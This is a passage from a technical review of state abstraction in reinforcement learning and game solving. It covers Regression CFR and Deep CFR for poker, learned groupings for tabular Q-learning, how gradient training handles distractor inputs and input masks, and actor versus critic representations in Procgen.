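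Waugh and colleagues proved that finer groups can't increase a player's exploitability if the reduced game leaves the opponent unrestricted. The table's three rows with a fully informed opponent fit this result. But a game with one unrestricted player is usually too large to solve.

The problem doesn't arise in single-agent tasks, according to Sandholm, and it seems to be milder in large poker games than in Leduc. In experiments on limit Texas hold'em, finer groups did reduce exploitability, but a designer can't assume they will in a new game.

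### Letting a regression form the groups

Regression CFR, which Waugh and colleagues introduced in 2015, forms its groups while it solves the game. It builds on the observation that clustering is already a simple form of regression. Let f(I) be the group of information set I. In one iteration of CFR on the reduced game, the regret of a group g is the sum of its members' regrets:

R̃(g, a) = Σ R(I, a), over all I with f(I) = g

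The program then uses R̃(f(I), a) in place of the true regret R(I, a) at every member of the group. Dividing the sum by the number of members would give their average regret, which is the single prediction with the least squared error over the group. The division doesn't affect regret matching, which depends only on the proportions between the regrets. Clustering therefore amounts to predicting regrets with a function that must be constant within each group.

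Suppose one hand has regrets of 4 for raising and −2 for calling, and another has −1 and 3. If the hands are in separate groups, the first always raises and the second always calls. If they share a group, the regrets sum to 3 for raising and 1 for calling, so both hands raise 75% of the time.

Regression CFR replaces the constant-per-group function with any regression model that predicts regrets from features of the situation and the action. In each iteration, it computes the current strategy by applying regret matching to the predictions, plays through the game, adds the new regrets to its training data and refits the model.

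In their experiments, Waugh and colleagues used a regression tree. The tree splits the data by whichever feature, such as pot size, most reduces the prediction error, and then splits each part again until the improvement becomes too small. Each final branch predicts the average regret of its data, so it acts as a group. The splits depend on the regrets, and the algorithm fits a new tree in every iteration, so the groups can change as the strategy changes. A linear model would give soft groups instead.

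The method comes with a guarantee. Suppose the predicted average regrets at each information set are within ε of the true ones. After T iterations, a player's average regret for the whole game is at most

|I| √(G/T + 2ε√G)

where |I| is the number of the player's information sets and G is a constant that depends on the size of the payoffs. If both players' average regrets are below some value, their average strategies are within twice that value of an equilibrium. The first term under the root shrinks as training continues, but the second remains unless the predictions improve. It represents the permanent cost of merging situations that call for different strategies, and it applies equally to a fixed clustering.

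The bound covers the worst case and grows with the number of information sets, so it is of little use in a large game. *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games* (D'Orazio, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) later tightened it by removing a factor that depended on the number of actions, but the size of the game remains a factor.

Waugh and colleagues compared the tree with fixed groups in Leduc hold'em, where a full strategy has only 672 entries. The finest fixed grouping was J.Q.K from the 2009 experiments, which separates jacks, queens and kings but records only whether the shared card matches. Its strategy was sixteen times more exploitable than that of a regression tree 2% smaller. In every comparison at similar size, the fixed grouping's strategy was at least three and a half times more exploitable than the tree's. Larger trees gave less exploitable strategies,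 with no sign of the reversals that occurred with the fixed groups.

In head-to-head play, every tree beat the fixed groupings of similar size, and some trees beat larger ones. For example, a tree with 47% as many entries as the full strategy beat the fixed grouping J.Q.K, which has about two thirds as many entries as the full strategy.

The comparison favours the tree in one respect, since its eight features were enough to tell every situation in the game apart. The tree could therefore make any distinction that reduced its error, while the fixed groups had permanently lost the rank of an unmatched shared card. People chose the tree's features by hand, and the method had to go through the entire game in each iteration, which is impossible in full-scale poker.

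The rule that turns predictions into actions also matters when the groups are coarse. Regret matching gives no probability to an action with a negative predicted regret, so a small prediction error near zero can remove a good action entirely. D'Orazio and colleagues compared regret matching with a softmax rule, which gives every action some probability, in Leduc hold'em and the bidding card game goofspiel. Regret matching was usually better, but softmax could do as well or better when the model was a very rough approximation.

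### Replacing the table with a neural network

Deep CFR, by Brown and colleagues, brought this approach to large games. It uses a neural network instead of a regression tree, and it samples parts of the game instead of going through all of it. Each iteration works as follows:

1. For one player at a time, the program plays through part of the game, usually 10,000 times. It tries every action at that player's decisions, but samples a single action for the opponent and a single outcome for each deal of the cards.
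2. At each information set, it feeds the visible cards and the betting so far to a network, which predicts how good each action has been compared with the player's strategy. Regret matching turns these predictions into the current strategy.
3. Once it knows how the sampled games ended, the program records each action's advantage, which is its payoff minus the average payoff under the current strategy.
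4. The advantages go into a memory with room for 40 million information sets. When the memory is full, new entries replace old ones at random in such a way that every iteration remains represented.
5. The program trains a new network from scratch on the whole memory. Its predictions are approximately proportional to the regrets that tabular CFR would have stored, which is all that regret matching needs.

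After the last iteration, a separate network learns the average strategy from a second memory and plays the actual games.

For flop hold'em, each network had 98,948 parameters for over a billion information sets, or roughly one for every 10,000. Nobody specified which hands were similar, but the input still contained one grouping by design. The network adds up the codes of cards whose order doesn't matter, so the same two private cards give the same sum in either order.

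Brown and colleagues measured exploitability in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per game. Deep CFR reached 37, while NFSP, an earlier neural method, reached 47. Deep CFR was about as exploitable as a table with 3.6 million groups, which k-means had formed using poker-specific features. The table had 36 times as many groups as the network had parameters.

In full limit Texas hold'em, computing exploitability is much harder, so they had Deep CFR play against tables of three sizes:

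| Groups in the opposing table | Deep CFR's result (thousandths of a big blind per game) |
| --- | --- |
| 3.3 million | +6 ± 2 |
| 33 million | −6 ± 2 |
| 330 million | −11 ± 2 |

The network beat the smallest table but lost to the two larger ones. The losses were small by poker standards. For comparison, human professionals lost by about 52 in 2007 to Polaris, a program whose largest tables had roughly 300 million groups. Direct matches don't measure exploitability, because the opponent doesn't search for the network's weaknesses.

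The method's results depend heavily on the training procedure. When the program kept adjusting one network instead of training a new one in each iteration, the final exploitability was about 50% higher. Brown and colleagues suspect that a single network gets stuck in poor solutions as its target changes. When the memory kept only the most recent samples, exploitability began to rise once the memory was full. With fewer training steps per iteration, the method converged just as fast but to a more exploitable strategy.

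Deep CFR has a convergence guarantee of the same form as Regression CFR's. The remaining regret is proportional to the number of information sets times the square root of the network's excess prediction error.

### Neural solvers after Deep CFR

Later work has mostly tried to remove the need for a simulator. Deep CFR returns to the same point in a game to try every action there, which is impossible if the program can only play games from start to finish. Deep CFR can learn from single playthroughs instead, but then its estimates become very noisy.

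*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier attempts to deal with the noise. DREAM, from 2020, trains an additional network to estimate the value of each position and uses the estimates as a baseline. ESCHER, from 2023, computes regrets directly from such a network. This requires very accurate value estimates, so the network takes a long time to train.

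The paper's two algorithms keep DREAM's baseline but change how regrets accumulate. The network's training target is the newly measured advantage plus its own previous prediction, with negative predictions set to zero and the rest slightly reduced. This form of bootstrapping replaces the memory of all past iterations and allows the network to imitate faster versions of CFR that weight recent iterations more heavily.

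In most of eight smaller games, the two new algorithms approached equilibrium faster than DREAM and the single-playthrough version of Deep CFR. In flop hold'em, all four played against five programs that follow fixed rules, such as playing aggressively or bluffing often. The new algorithms won 11.6 and 11.3 chips per game on average, while DREAM lost 2.0 and Deep CFR lost 7.8.

These results show clear progress among neural methods that work without a simulator. Xu and colleagues didn't include a large clustered table, so it's unclear whether these methods now beat one. Playing against rule-based opponents is also a weaker test than measuring exploitability.

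### Learned groups in a table for a single agent

Experiments outside poker show that an agent can do very well with groups fixed before it starts to learn. In *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control*, Asadi, Abel and Littman (2020) trained a neural network to produce the groups, then gave them to ordinary tabular Q-learning.

Their method starts with a policy that already performs the task well. It records which action a this policy takes in many states s. The network outputs the probability φ(c|s) that state s belongs to group c, and each group has its own action probabilities π(a|c). Training adjusts the network to maximise

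Σ log Σ over c of φ(c|s) π(a|c)

This is the log-probability of the recorded actions for an agent that can see only the groups. States in which the expert acts similarly therefore tend to end up in the same group.

One test was Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with eight state variables, including its position, speed and angle. Landing earns 100 points, crashing loses 100, and using a thruster loses 0.3 per step. The groups were trained on 10,000 samples from a policy that could already land reliably or come close. With these groups, tabular Q-learning learned to land reliably in about 50 episodes. Q-learning with a linear model never found a reasonable policy, even with eight times as much data.

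They then removed the extra rewards that guide the spacecraft towards the landing zone. They knew of no algorithm that had solved this harder version from scratch. With groups from the original version, Q-learning landed the spacecraft four times out of five by the end of 500 episodes.

Abel's thesis *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) directly compares the groups learned from the expert with other ways of representing the state. One used features from a deep Q-network (DQN) trained on the same task; a DQN is a neural network that learns action values. Two others divided the state space into regular cells. On Lunar Lander, only the groups learned from the expert led to good policies.

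The comparison tested only how useful the DQN's features were to another learner, not whether the table outperformed the DQN. The successful groups also came from a neural network, and from a policy that had already solved the task or something close to it, so the chicken-and-egg problem of poker remains. The method does offer a way to reuse a solution when the task changes. In Puddle World, where an agent has to reach a corner while avoiding puddles, groups trained on three goal corners helped Q-learning reach the fourth within a few episodes.

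The groups are also based on policy-irrelevance, the loosest of the four criteria, so Q-learning could have converged to a worse policy. Asadi and colleagues mention this risk, but it didn't occur in their experiments.

Fixed groups can limit learning when training is long. In another experiment from the thesis, Abel grouped the cells of an 11 × 11 grid with four rooms, again by how an expert acted in them. A setting β controlled the trade-off between having few groups and imitating the expert closely. At β = 1 there were about four groups, roughly one for each direction of movement. Within 100 episodes, Q-learning did best with this setting, and both coarser and finer groups slowed it down. After 1,000 episodes, however, Q-learning without groups had overtaken every grouped version, because it could still improve towards the best policy while the others were limited to policies their groups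 could express.

### What speaks for each choice

A designer can inspect fixed groups directly. If a poker program plays two hands alike, the designer can look up whether they share a group, and can split that group without changing the program's entries for any other. Deep CFR has no such list of groups. The method of Asadi and colleagues is in between, because its network assigns each state to numbered groups. In Puddle World, a map of these groups shows that neighbouring areas with the same best direction are grouped together.

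With a single agent, the convergence results and loss bounds for state abstractions favour fixed groups, but this advantage largely disappears in games. Tabular CFR reliably solves the reduced game, but the solution may be poor in the full one. The neural guarantees apply to the full game, but with a billion information sets they permit almost any loss. Designers of either type of program have to measure how well it plays, and weaknesses that a determined opponent would find may not show up in average results. Fu and colleagues note that testing a clustering also takes a lot of computation, because designers have to solve the reduced game first.

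The choice often depends on how much the designer knows about the domain. Researchers spent years developing statistics that describe poker hands, and a designer facing a new game has nothing comparable. Deep CFR, which learns its groups, needed only the cards and the bets as input. But when a merge is known to be harmless, there is no reason to leave it to training. For example, the order in which a player receives two private cards never matters, so building this into the input saves training data without reducing reward.

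Which method is more efficient depends on whether time, memory or samples are scarce. Reading a table takes almost no time, whereas Deep CFR runs a network at every decision and trains a new one in every iteration. But Deep CFR needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than a table that merged only equivalent hands. If samples are quick to generate and memory is plentiful, a large table may still be the better choice, as it was in the limit hold'em matches. If each sample requires a slow simulation or a real robot, the network's overhead matters less. DeepStack combined the two by solving small parts of the game with tabular CFR as they came up and using a neural network to estimate the value of everything beyond them.

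## How gradient training leads a network to ignore an input

A network's implicit groups come from interference, the effect that a correction at one history has on the output at others.

### How one correction spreads

The formula for interference follows from a single update. If the estimate for some action at h₁ is too low by δ, gradient descent changes the parameters by Δw = η δ ∇Q(h₁). This moves the estimate at h₂ by approximately ∇Q(h₂) · Δw, which is ηδ times the inner product of the two gradients. The terms left out are of the order of the squared parameter change, so they hardly matter when steps are small. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, extend the formula to a whole set of training data. Let ρ(h₁) be the share of the data that comes from h₁, and K(h₁, h₂) the inner product of the two gradients. Then

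ΔQ(h₂) ≈ η Σ ρ(h₁) K(h₁, h₂) δ(h₁), summed over all h₁

Every estimate therefore moves in response to errors at other histories, and common histories have more influence than rare ones.

In a hard partition, K is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, and a table is the extreme case with one history per group. In the soft partition of Singh and colleagues, the gradient with respect to a group's value is the history's degree of membership in that group, so

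K(h₁, h₂) = Σₓ P(x|h₁) P(x|h₂)

Suppose h₁ belongs 70% to one group and 30% to another, while h₂ belongs 20% to the first and 80% to the second. A correction at h₁ then changes the estimate at h₁ by 0.58ηδ and the estimate at h₂ by 0.38ηδ.

A network's inner products are graded in the same way. Its gradient at a history acts like a list of memberships, except that the entries can be negative and need not add up to 1. In this sense, every network has a soft partition without anyone specifying it. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) makes the same point that states influence each other's values even when nothing in the training objective requires an abstraction.

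At the start of training, the partition reflects only how similar the inputs look. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, studied networks with infinitely wide layers, where K can be calculated exactly. They proved that K stays constant throughout value learning, even as the training data change. For a standard fully connected network, it depends only on the angle between the two inputs. Applying their formula to the corridor, with the features coded as +1 and −1 as before, gives:

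| Features in which two histories differ | K in the linear model (scaled) | K in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | 1 |
| one | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| two | 0 | 0.16 |
| all three | −0.5 | −0.03 |

As in the linear model, a correction for one corridor spreads as strongly to a corridor with the opposite arrow as to one with the other wall colour. The network can still learn to ignore the colour, because blue and green corridors with the same arrow push the estimate in the same direction. Left and right arrows push it in opposite directions, so the arrow ends up with a large effect on the output.

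How far one update spreads and whether two outputs end up equal are therefore separate questions. In a network of ordinary width, K also changes during training. (It changes differently when the targets contain the network's own estimates, according to *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020).)

### Following a distractor through training

Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, worked out what happens to a single distractor in a linear model. The target is mX + c, where X is a normally distributed input with mean 0 and variance 1. The distractor D is uniform between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the target. The model is

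f = w₀ + w₁X + w₂D

This is equivalent to training a critic on a task that lasts a single step. They used expected updates, which average over all possible data, so sampling noise plays no role. With step size η, the updates are:

w₀ ← (1 − η)w₀ − (η/2)w₂ + ηc

w₁ ← (1 − η)w₁ + ηm

w₂ ← (1 − η/3)w₂ − (η/2)w₀ + (η/2)c

The factor 1/2 is the mean of D, and 1/3 is the mean of D². Without the distractor, the update for w₀ loses its middle term. With m = c = 1, η = 0.1 and all weights starting at 0, the weights develop as follows:

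| Step | w₀ without the distractor | w₀ with the distractor | w₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.188 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.264 | 0.131 |
| 23 | 0.911 | 0.774 | 0.339 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.215 |
| 500 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.015 |

The distractor's weight rises at first because the estimates start out 1 too low on average. D is never negative, so giving it a positive weight raises the estimates and reduces the error, much as raising the constant does.

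At step 23, when w₂ peaks, the average estimate is 0.774 + 0.339/2 = 0.94, which is nearly right. But averaged over X, the model predicts 0.77 when D is 0 and 1.11 when D is 1. The remaining errors depend on D, so they push w₂ down and w₀ up. Once the average is right, w₂ changes by only −ηw₂/12 per step, where 1/12 is the variance of D. Solving the update equations for w₀ and w₂ together shows that w₂ and the error in w₀ eventually shrink by 0.66% per step. As a result, w₀ takes 471 steps to come within 0.01 of its target, compared with 44 without the distractor.

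More data can't speed this up, since the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount. The weight of the relevant input, w₁, isn't affected, because X has mean 0 and is independent of D.

The detour comes from the distractor's nonzero mean. If D were uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, the terms that link w₀ and w₂ would vanish, and a w₂ that started at 0 would stay there. A real network starts with random weights, so w₂ would still have to decay to 0, which is slow when D has a small variance. Rescaling every input to mean 0 and variance 1 solves both problems in the linear model, where w₂ then decays as fast as w₁ is learned, but it may help less in a deep network.

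### Forty distractors in simulated robots

Senapati and Hanna tested how much distractors hurt real agents on 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies must walk, swim, hop or reach for a target. They added 40 distractors to the inputs. Half were random numbers, redrawn at every step around a fixed offset. The other half were fixed linear functions of the agent's action, so the agent could control them, but they affected neither the reward nor the body's movements.

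The experiments used three common actor-critic algorithms, SAC, TD3 and PPO, with 10 random seeds. SAC and TD3 agents trained on one million steps of experience, and PPO agents on three million. An "oracle" agent received only the relevant inputs.

On average across the 12 tasks, ordinary networks that received all the inputs did worse than the oracle with all three algorithms. Both agents faced the same control problem, so the gap comes from having to learn which inputs to ignore.

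Part of the gap for SAC and TD3 may instead come from a change at test time. Senapati and Hanna tested those agents in environments with newly drawn offsets and new linear functions, so an agent could lose reward by reacting to offsets it had never encountered. But they measured PPO on its own training episodes, and it also fell short of the oracle, so distractors hurt learning even without such a change.

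### What limited data adds

Distractors do even more harm in real training, where the samples are noisy. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) traces this to a symmetry of fully connected networks. When the initial weights are random with no preferred direction, plain gradient descent learns exactly as well if the inputs are rotated so that each new one is a mixture of all the old ones. It therefore can't benefit from the target depending on one input rather than on a mixture.

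They proved a lower bound on the resulting error. Let there be d inputs, of which only one matters, with kd training examples and label noise of variance σ². On a scale where always predicting 0 has an error of 1, the expected error of any such method is at least

((d − 1)/d) · σ²/(σ² + k)

With 100 inputs, σ² = 1 and 900 examples, that is 0.099, or about a tenth of the original error, even with nine examples per input.

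Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, found the same problem when the labels are random yes-or-no outcomes. With n examples and d inputs, the excess error is at least of order (d − 1)/n. Writing each weight as a product of two parameters, wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, reduces the error to order (s log d)/n, where s is the number of relevant inputs. With one relevant input among 100, the numerator falls from 99 to about 4.6, ignoring constant factors.

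The product helps because the gradient for uᵢ contains vᵢ as a factor, and vice versa. When both start small, a weight that has begun to grow speeds up, while one that only receives noise stays near zero for a long time. The model eventually fits the noise too, so training has to stop before then. Warmuth and colleagues also found that in their linear problems, Adam, a widely used optimiser that scales each parameter's step separately, learned the noise before the signal.

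An earlier experiment shows how severe the effect can be in reinforcement learning. In *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023) added nine times as many pure noise inputs to the 376 inputs of a simulated humanoid. An ordinary TD3 agent reached a return of 817. For a second agent, they removed 80% of the connections from the input layer. Every 1,000 steps, their method dropped the weakest 5% of the remaining connections and added the same number at random places. This agent reached 4,968, with about a quarter as many parameters in its policy network. The difference was smaller on a simpler running robot, also with 90% noise, where the ordinary agent reached 9,453 and the sparse agent 11,086.

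The noise inputs had mean 0, so the detour through the constant can't explain the ordinary agent's failure. Having fewer connections helped by itself, since a sparse layer with fixed connections also beat the ordinary network on the humanoid task.

Distractors can be more harmful than pure noise if they happen to correlate with something useful. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) argues that a large enough policy could learn to ignore them, but that limited training can lead a policy to overvalue inputs that correlate with the state or with how far the episode has progressed.

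### A mask for the inputs

Senapati and Hanna's remedy is a small change to the network. Each input xᵢ gets one extra parameter θᵢ, and the network receives gᵢxᵢ instead of xᵢ, where

gᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−θᵢ))

The mask value gᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. It doesn't depend on the current observation, so the mask suits inputs that are irrelevant throughout a task. The agent learns gᵢ from its ordinary training signal, without the auxiliary losses that many other methods use.

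With the mask, the agents learned faster and came closer to the oracle. Senapati and Hanna also compared the mask with CBM, which trains models of the reward and the environment to decide which inputs to keep. CBM did nearly as well as the mask on the walker and cheetah tasks, for which it was developed, but much worse on average across all 12 tasks. MaDi, whose mask changes with each observation, matched the simple mask when combined with TD3 but did worse with SAC.

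In a small task with a one-dimensional state and 20 distractors, a deep Q-network with the mask estimated the true action values more accurately than one without it in most of the 20 states tested.

How clearly the mask separated the inputs varied:

- On reacher-hard, where an arm has to reach a small target, SAC drove all but two mask values close to 0 or 1.
- On swimmer6, a harder task for the agent, the values stayed spread out, although relevant inputs still ranked above distractors.
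- On hopper-stand, the mask became sharp with SAC and stayed diffuse with PPO.

Masks tended to be sharper where the agent performed well. This correlation doesn't show which causes which, because an agent that learns a task well also gets a clearer signal about which inputs matter.

The linear model only partly explains how the mask works. Adding masks to it gives these updates for the distractor:

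w₂ ← w₂ − η g₂ B

θ₂ ← θ₂ − η w₂ g₂ (1 − g₂) B

where B = w₀/2 + w₂g₂/3 − c/2

Senapati and Hanna point out that w₂B is typically positive when the distractor contributes a lot to the output, so the update lowers the mask. But if the weights start at zero, B is negative at first, and the mask opens slightly before it closes again.

The mask also can't close very far. Both updates contain B, and for small steps they keep θ₂ + exp(θ₂) − w₂²/2 constant. In the simulations of the linear model, the initial weights were at most 0.71 in size, so g₂ can't fall below about 0.46. The distractor's influence disappears because w₂ shrinks, while the mask stays near 0.5. The nearly closed masks in the robot tasks must have some other cause, perhaps noisy updates or the choice of optimiser.

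A mask value alone doesn't measure an input's relevance, because a later weight of 10 fully compensates for a mask value of 0.1.

In an actor-critic agent, either network's loss can train the mask. Training one mask with only the actor's loss or only the critic's worked about as well as giving SAC a separate mask for each network. But when both losses trained a single shared mask, its values became useless and the agents got almost no reward. Senapati and Hanna conclude that the two losses pull the mask in conflicting directions. In these tasks, a mask trained for one network also worked for the other, so the two don't seem to need very different inputs. The conflict may therefore come more from how the losses change the mask during training than from which inputs each network ends up needing.

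### Inputs that never varied

So far, every distractor has varied during training, which gave the network evidence that it didn't matter. If an input stays constant during training, the network learns nothing about how to respond when that input changes, even though the network predicts well on the training data.

In the linear model, one can compare the two cases exactly. Suppose again that m = c = 1, and that w₂ happens to start at 0.3 while the other weights start at 0. After long training:

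| The distractor during training | Final w₀ | Final w₂ | Error on training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| varied between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| always 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| always 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 |

When D is always 0 during training, the gradient for w₂ is also 0, so w₂ keeps its random initial value. This makes the model's response to a later change in D arbitrary. If D changes to 1 after training, the first model's estimate stays the same, while the second model's rises by 0.3, the value its w₂ started with.

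When the distractor D is always 1, it is indistinguishable from the constant term. The gradients for w₀ and w₂ are then identical, so training splits the constant part of the estimate between the two weights. If D then drops to 0, the estimate falls by 0.65, even though the target hasn't changed.

The same would happen in the corridor if every training episode had blue walls, coded as +1. If the weights started at zero, the linear model for left turns would split its constant of 2.75 equally between w₀ and the weight for the walls. In a green corridor the two halves would cancel, making every estimate for left turns 2.75 too low. Estimates for right turns would fall by the same amount, so the agent would still turn the correct way. With random starting weights, the two estimates could shift by different amounts, and the agent might turn the wrong way.

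*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that when an input, or a combination of inputs, is always zero in training, the first-layer weights along that direction keep their random initial values. The proof covers classifiers with one hidden layer, with only the first layer of weights trained. The gradient for a first-layer weight is the input's value times an error signal, so the gradient along that direction is always zero.

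With high probability, the output's sensitivity to the unused directions is then at least √(kℓ/(2md)), where k/m is the fraction of active hidden units and ℓ/d is the fraction of directions that the data never use. If both fractions are one half, the sensitivity is at least 0.35, compared with 0 for a network that ignores those directions. When there are enough unused directions, a small change along a single one of them can flip the classification of many inputs.

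The same argument about gradients applies to a value network. It also shows how to weaken the network's response to changes along unused directions, such as by starting with smaller weights. In experiments with a three-layer network, Melamed and colleagues found that smaller initial weights made the output more robust to these changes and barely affected its robustness along the other directions.

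Another way is to add a penalty on squared weights, which shrinks each untrained weight by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, where λ is the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the weight halves about every 69,000 steps. The penalty doesn't help with an input that is always 1, because the sum of squares is smallest when the constant term and the input's weight are equal. Subtracting each input's training average first would reduce this to the case where the input is always 0.

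Both methods make the network ignore an input it has no evidence about. This is a reasonable default if the designer knows the input is irrelevant, but training hasn't tested whether it is. The training error is 0 in all three rows of the table, so it can't show which case applies. The designer can find out by recording how much each input varied during training.

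## What a value network keeps and what a policy network keeps

An actor-critic agent trains two networks on the same episodes. The actor only has to choose good actions, so it can merge histories that share a best action, even when their expected returns differ. The critic has to predict returns, so it must separate any histories with different expected returns.

At the junction in the corridor, the actor needs only the arrow. A critic usually estimates V, which at the junction equals the prize once the actor always turns the right way, so the critic then needs only the prize.

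| Network | What it must separate at the junction | Smallest number of groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | left arrow, right arrow | 2 |
| V under the best policy | prize of 10, prize of 1 | 2 |
| Q* | every combination of arrow and prize | 4 |

The critic's two groups indicate how much reward is at stake but not which way to turn, so an actor that received only those groups would lose half the reward.

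The critic's groups also depend on the current policy. Suppose that early in training the actor turns left 80% of the time, whichever way the arrow points. With a prize of 10, a left-arrow history is worth 8 and a right-arrow history is worth 2, so the critic has to separate the arrows. As the actor improves, both values rise to 10 and the critic no longer has to separate them.

### Four measures of what an encoder keeps

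Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether trained networks differ in this way. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

It is 0 if the variables are independent. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat narrows 200 equally likely possibilities to about 74. In the corridor, the arrow carries 0.69 nats of information about the best turn and none about the prize.

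Their agents trained on a fixed set of game levels. Let Z be the encoder's internal vector at one step, Z′ the vector at the next step, A the action in between, L the level and V the return that followed. The four measures are:

- I(Z; L), how well the internal vector identifies the training level.
- I(Z; V), how well it predicts the return.
- I((Z, Z′); A), how well two consecutive vectors reveal the action between them.
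- I(Z; Z′), how well one vector predicts the next.

If the last two are as high as they would be for the full state, the internal vectors form their own Markov decision process under the current policy. The value network can estimate values and the policy network can choose actions well without this property.

### An assembly line and its two reduced problems

Garcin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. Each level has its own number, order and types of parts. At every step, the agent sees the line and accepts or rejects the next part. A correct decision receives a higher reward than a mistake. The episode ends when the agent accepts a defective part or reaches the end of the line.

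The actor's smallest sufficient grouping has two groups, "accept" and "reject". The group determines the action, so I((Z, Z′); A) is as high as it can be. But whether this part is defective is independent of whether the next one is, so I(Z; Z′) is 0.

The critic's smallest grouping instead sorts histories by how many parts are left, because an agent that makes no mistakes earns the same reward for every part. If each correct decision earns 1 and there is no discounting, the values are 3, 2 and 1 for the last three parts. Each group leads to the next with certainty, which makes I(Z; Z′) high. The groups also carry information about the level, since only a long line can have ten parts left.

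The agent can't tell from the number of parts left whether the current part is defective. According to Garcin and colleagues, an actor limited to the critic's groups should reject everything, because that at least keeps the episode going. But accepting everything sometimes earns more. If one part in ten is defective, mistakes earn 0, and three parts are left, accepting everything earns 2.4 on average and rejecting everything earns 0.3. Both are less than the 3 the agent could earn by looking at the parts.

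An actor that keeps more information than it needs can overfit. It might learn that a line with three parts is always level 1, and that in level 1 the triangle is defective. This works perfectly in training but fails on a new line with three parts. But some information about the level is unavoidable. If half the parts are defective in one level and few are in another, even the groups "accept" and "reject" carry some information about the level.

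### Separate and shared encoders in Procgen

The experiments used Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their levels automatically. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps. The table shows how the four measures changed for PPO when the actor and the critic had separate encoders instead of a shared one.

| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
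| the training level, I(Z; L) | −20% | +35% |
| the return, I(Z; V) | +37% | +41% |
| the action taken, I((Z, Z′); A) | +23% | −48% |
| the next internal vector, I(Z; Z′) | −96% | +324% |

Seven of the eight entries fit the assembly line example. The exception is the separate actor's 37% gain in information about returns, which it was not trained to predict. Garcin and colleagues traced the gain to the agent's observations, which contained more information about value when the actor was separate. The two networks extracted about the same share of the value information available to them, 89% for the shared encoder and 90% for the separate actor. The critic can affect the observations because its estimates enter the actor's updates and so influence what the agent does.

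The difference in level information arose in the encoder itself. A shared encoder extracted 65% of this information, while the separate actor's encoder extracted 52% and the separate critic's extracted 88%.

The comparison changed the number of training passes as well as the architecture. The shared network trained on each batch of data three times, the separate actor once, and the separate critic nine times. More passes give a network more opportunity to memorise levels, so the difference in objectives may not account for all of the gap.

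Separate encoders also led to better scores. Having more parameters doesn't explain the improvement, because an agent with separate encoders outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

### Level information and the generalisation gap

Garcin and colleagues give a bound that links level information to performance on new levels. If all values lie between −D/2 and D/2, and the agent trains on |L| levels, then

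average return on training levels − average return on all levels ≤ √(2D² · I(Z; L) / |L|)

where Z is the actor's internal vector. With values between −10 and 10, D is 20. For 200 levels and one nat of level information, the bound is √(2 × 400 × 1 / 200) = 2, or a tenth of the full range of values.

Fully identifying one of 200 equally likely levels takes ln 200 ≈ 5.3 nats, so the bound can't exceed 4.6 here. The bound grows with the square root of the level information, so cutting that information by 20% lowers the bound by only about 11%, from 2 to 1.8. The actual gap may be much smaller than the bound, and it needn't shrink when the bound does.

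### What a shared encoder compromises

A shared encoder has to keep every distinction that either network needs. At the junction, it has to keep four groups, whereas separate encoders would need only two each. If the encoder is large enough, the extra groups do little harm by themselves, but they give the actor information that helps it recognise training levels. If the encoder is too small, the distinctions compete for capacity, and it may lose some that the actor needs.

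Garcin and colleagues go further and argue that one encoder generally can't be optimal for both networks. This follows partly from their definition, which requires an optimal encoder to use as few groups as possible. A large shared encoder can still support both the best policy and exact values. (This is compatible with Senapati and Hanna's finding that one input mask can serve both networks, because networks can read the same inputs and still merge different histories.)

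Value information does not always harm an actor. Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO, regularly trains the actor's encoder to predict values as well. PPG's separate actor extracted 76% of the available level information, far more than PPO's, yet PPG scored higher. PPG does this extra training on data from 32 rounds of play at once. When Garcin and colleagues varied the amount of data, performance improved only with large, varied batches. They conclude that the actor benefits from value information that holds across levels, and that varied data favours learning this kind of information.

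Other additions to the actor's training gave mixed results. Data augmentation, which alters the images at random, helped all three algorithms tested. MICo, which arranges the internal vectors so that distances reflect differences in value, usually made the actor retain more information about the level and lowered its scores. A designer who adds a training objective to the actor should therefore check whether it makes the training levels easier to identify.

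### Early pictures of a value network's groups

Before researchers measured information in this way, they looked at maps of a network's internal vectors. They usually made these with t-SNE, which places high-dimensional vectors on a flat map and tries to keep close neighbours together. The 2015 DQN paper included such a map for Space Invaders, in which each point was the network's last internal vector for one game state. States that looked alike were mostly close together, but so were some that looked different but had similar predicted values. States from human play also fell among those from the agent's own play, so the grouping wasn't limited to situations that the agent's policy produces.

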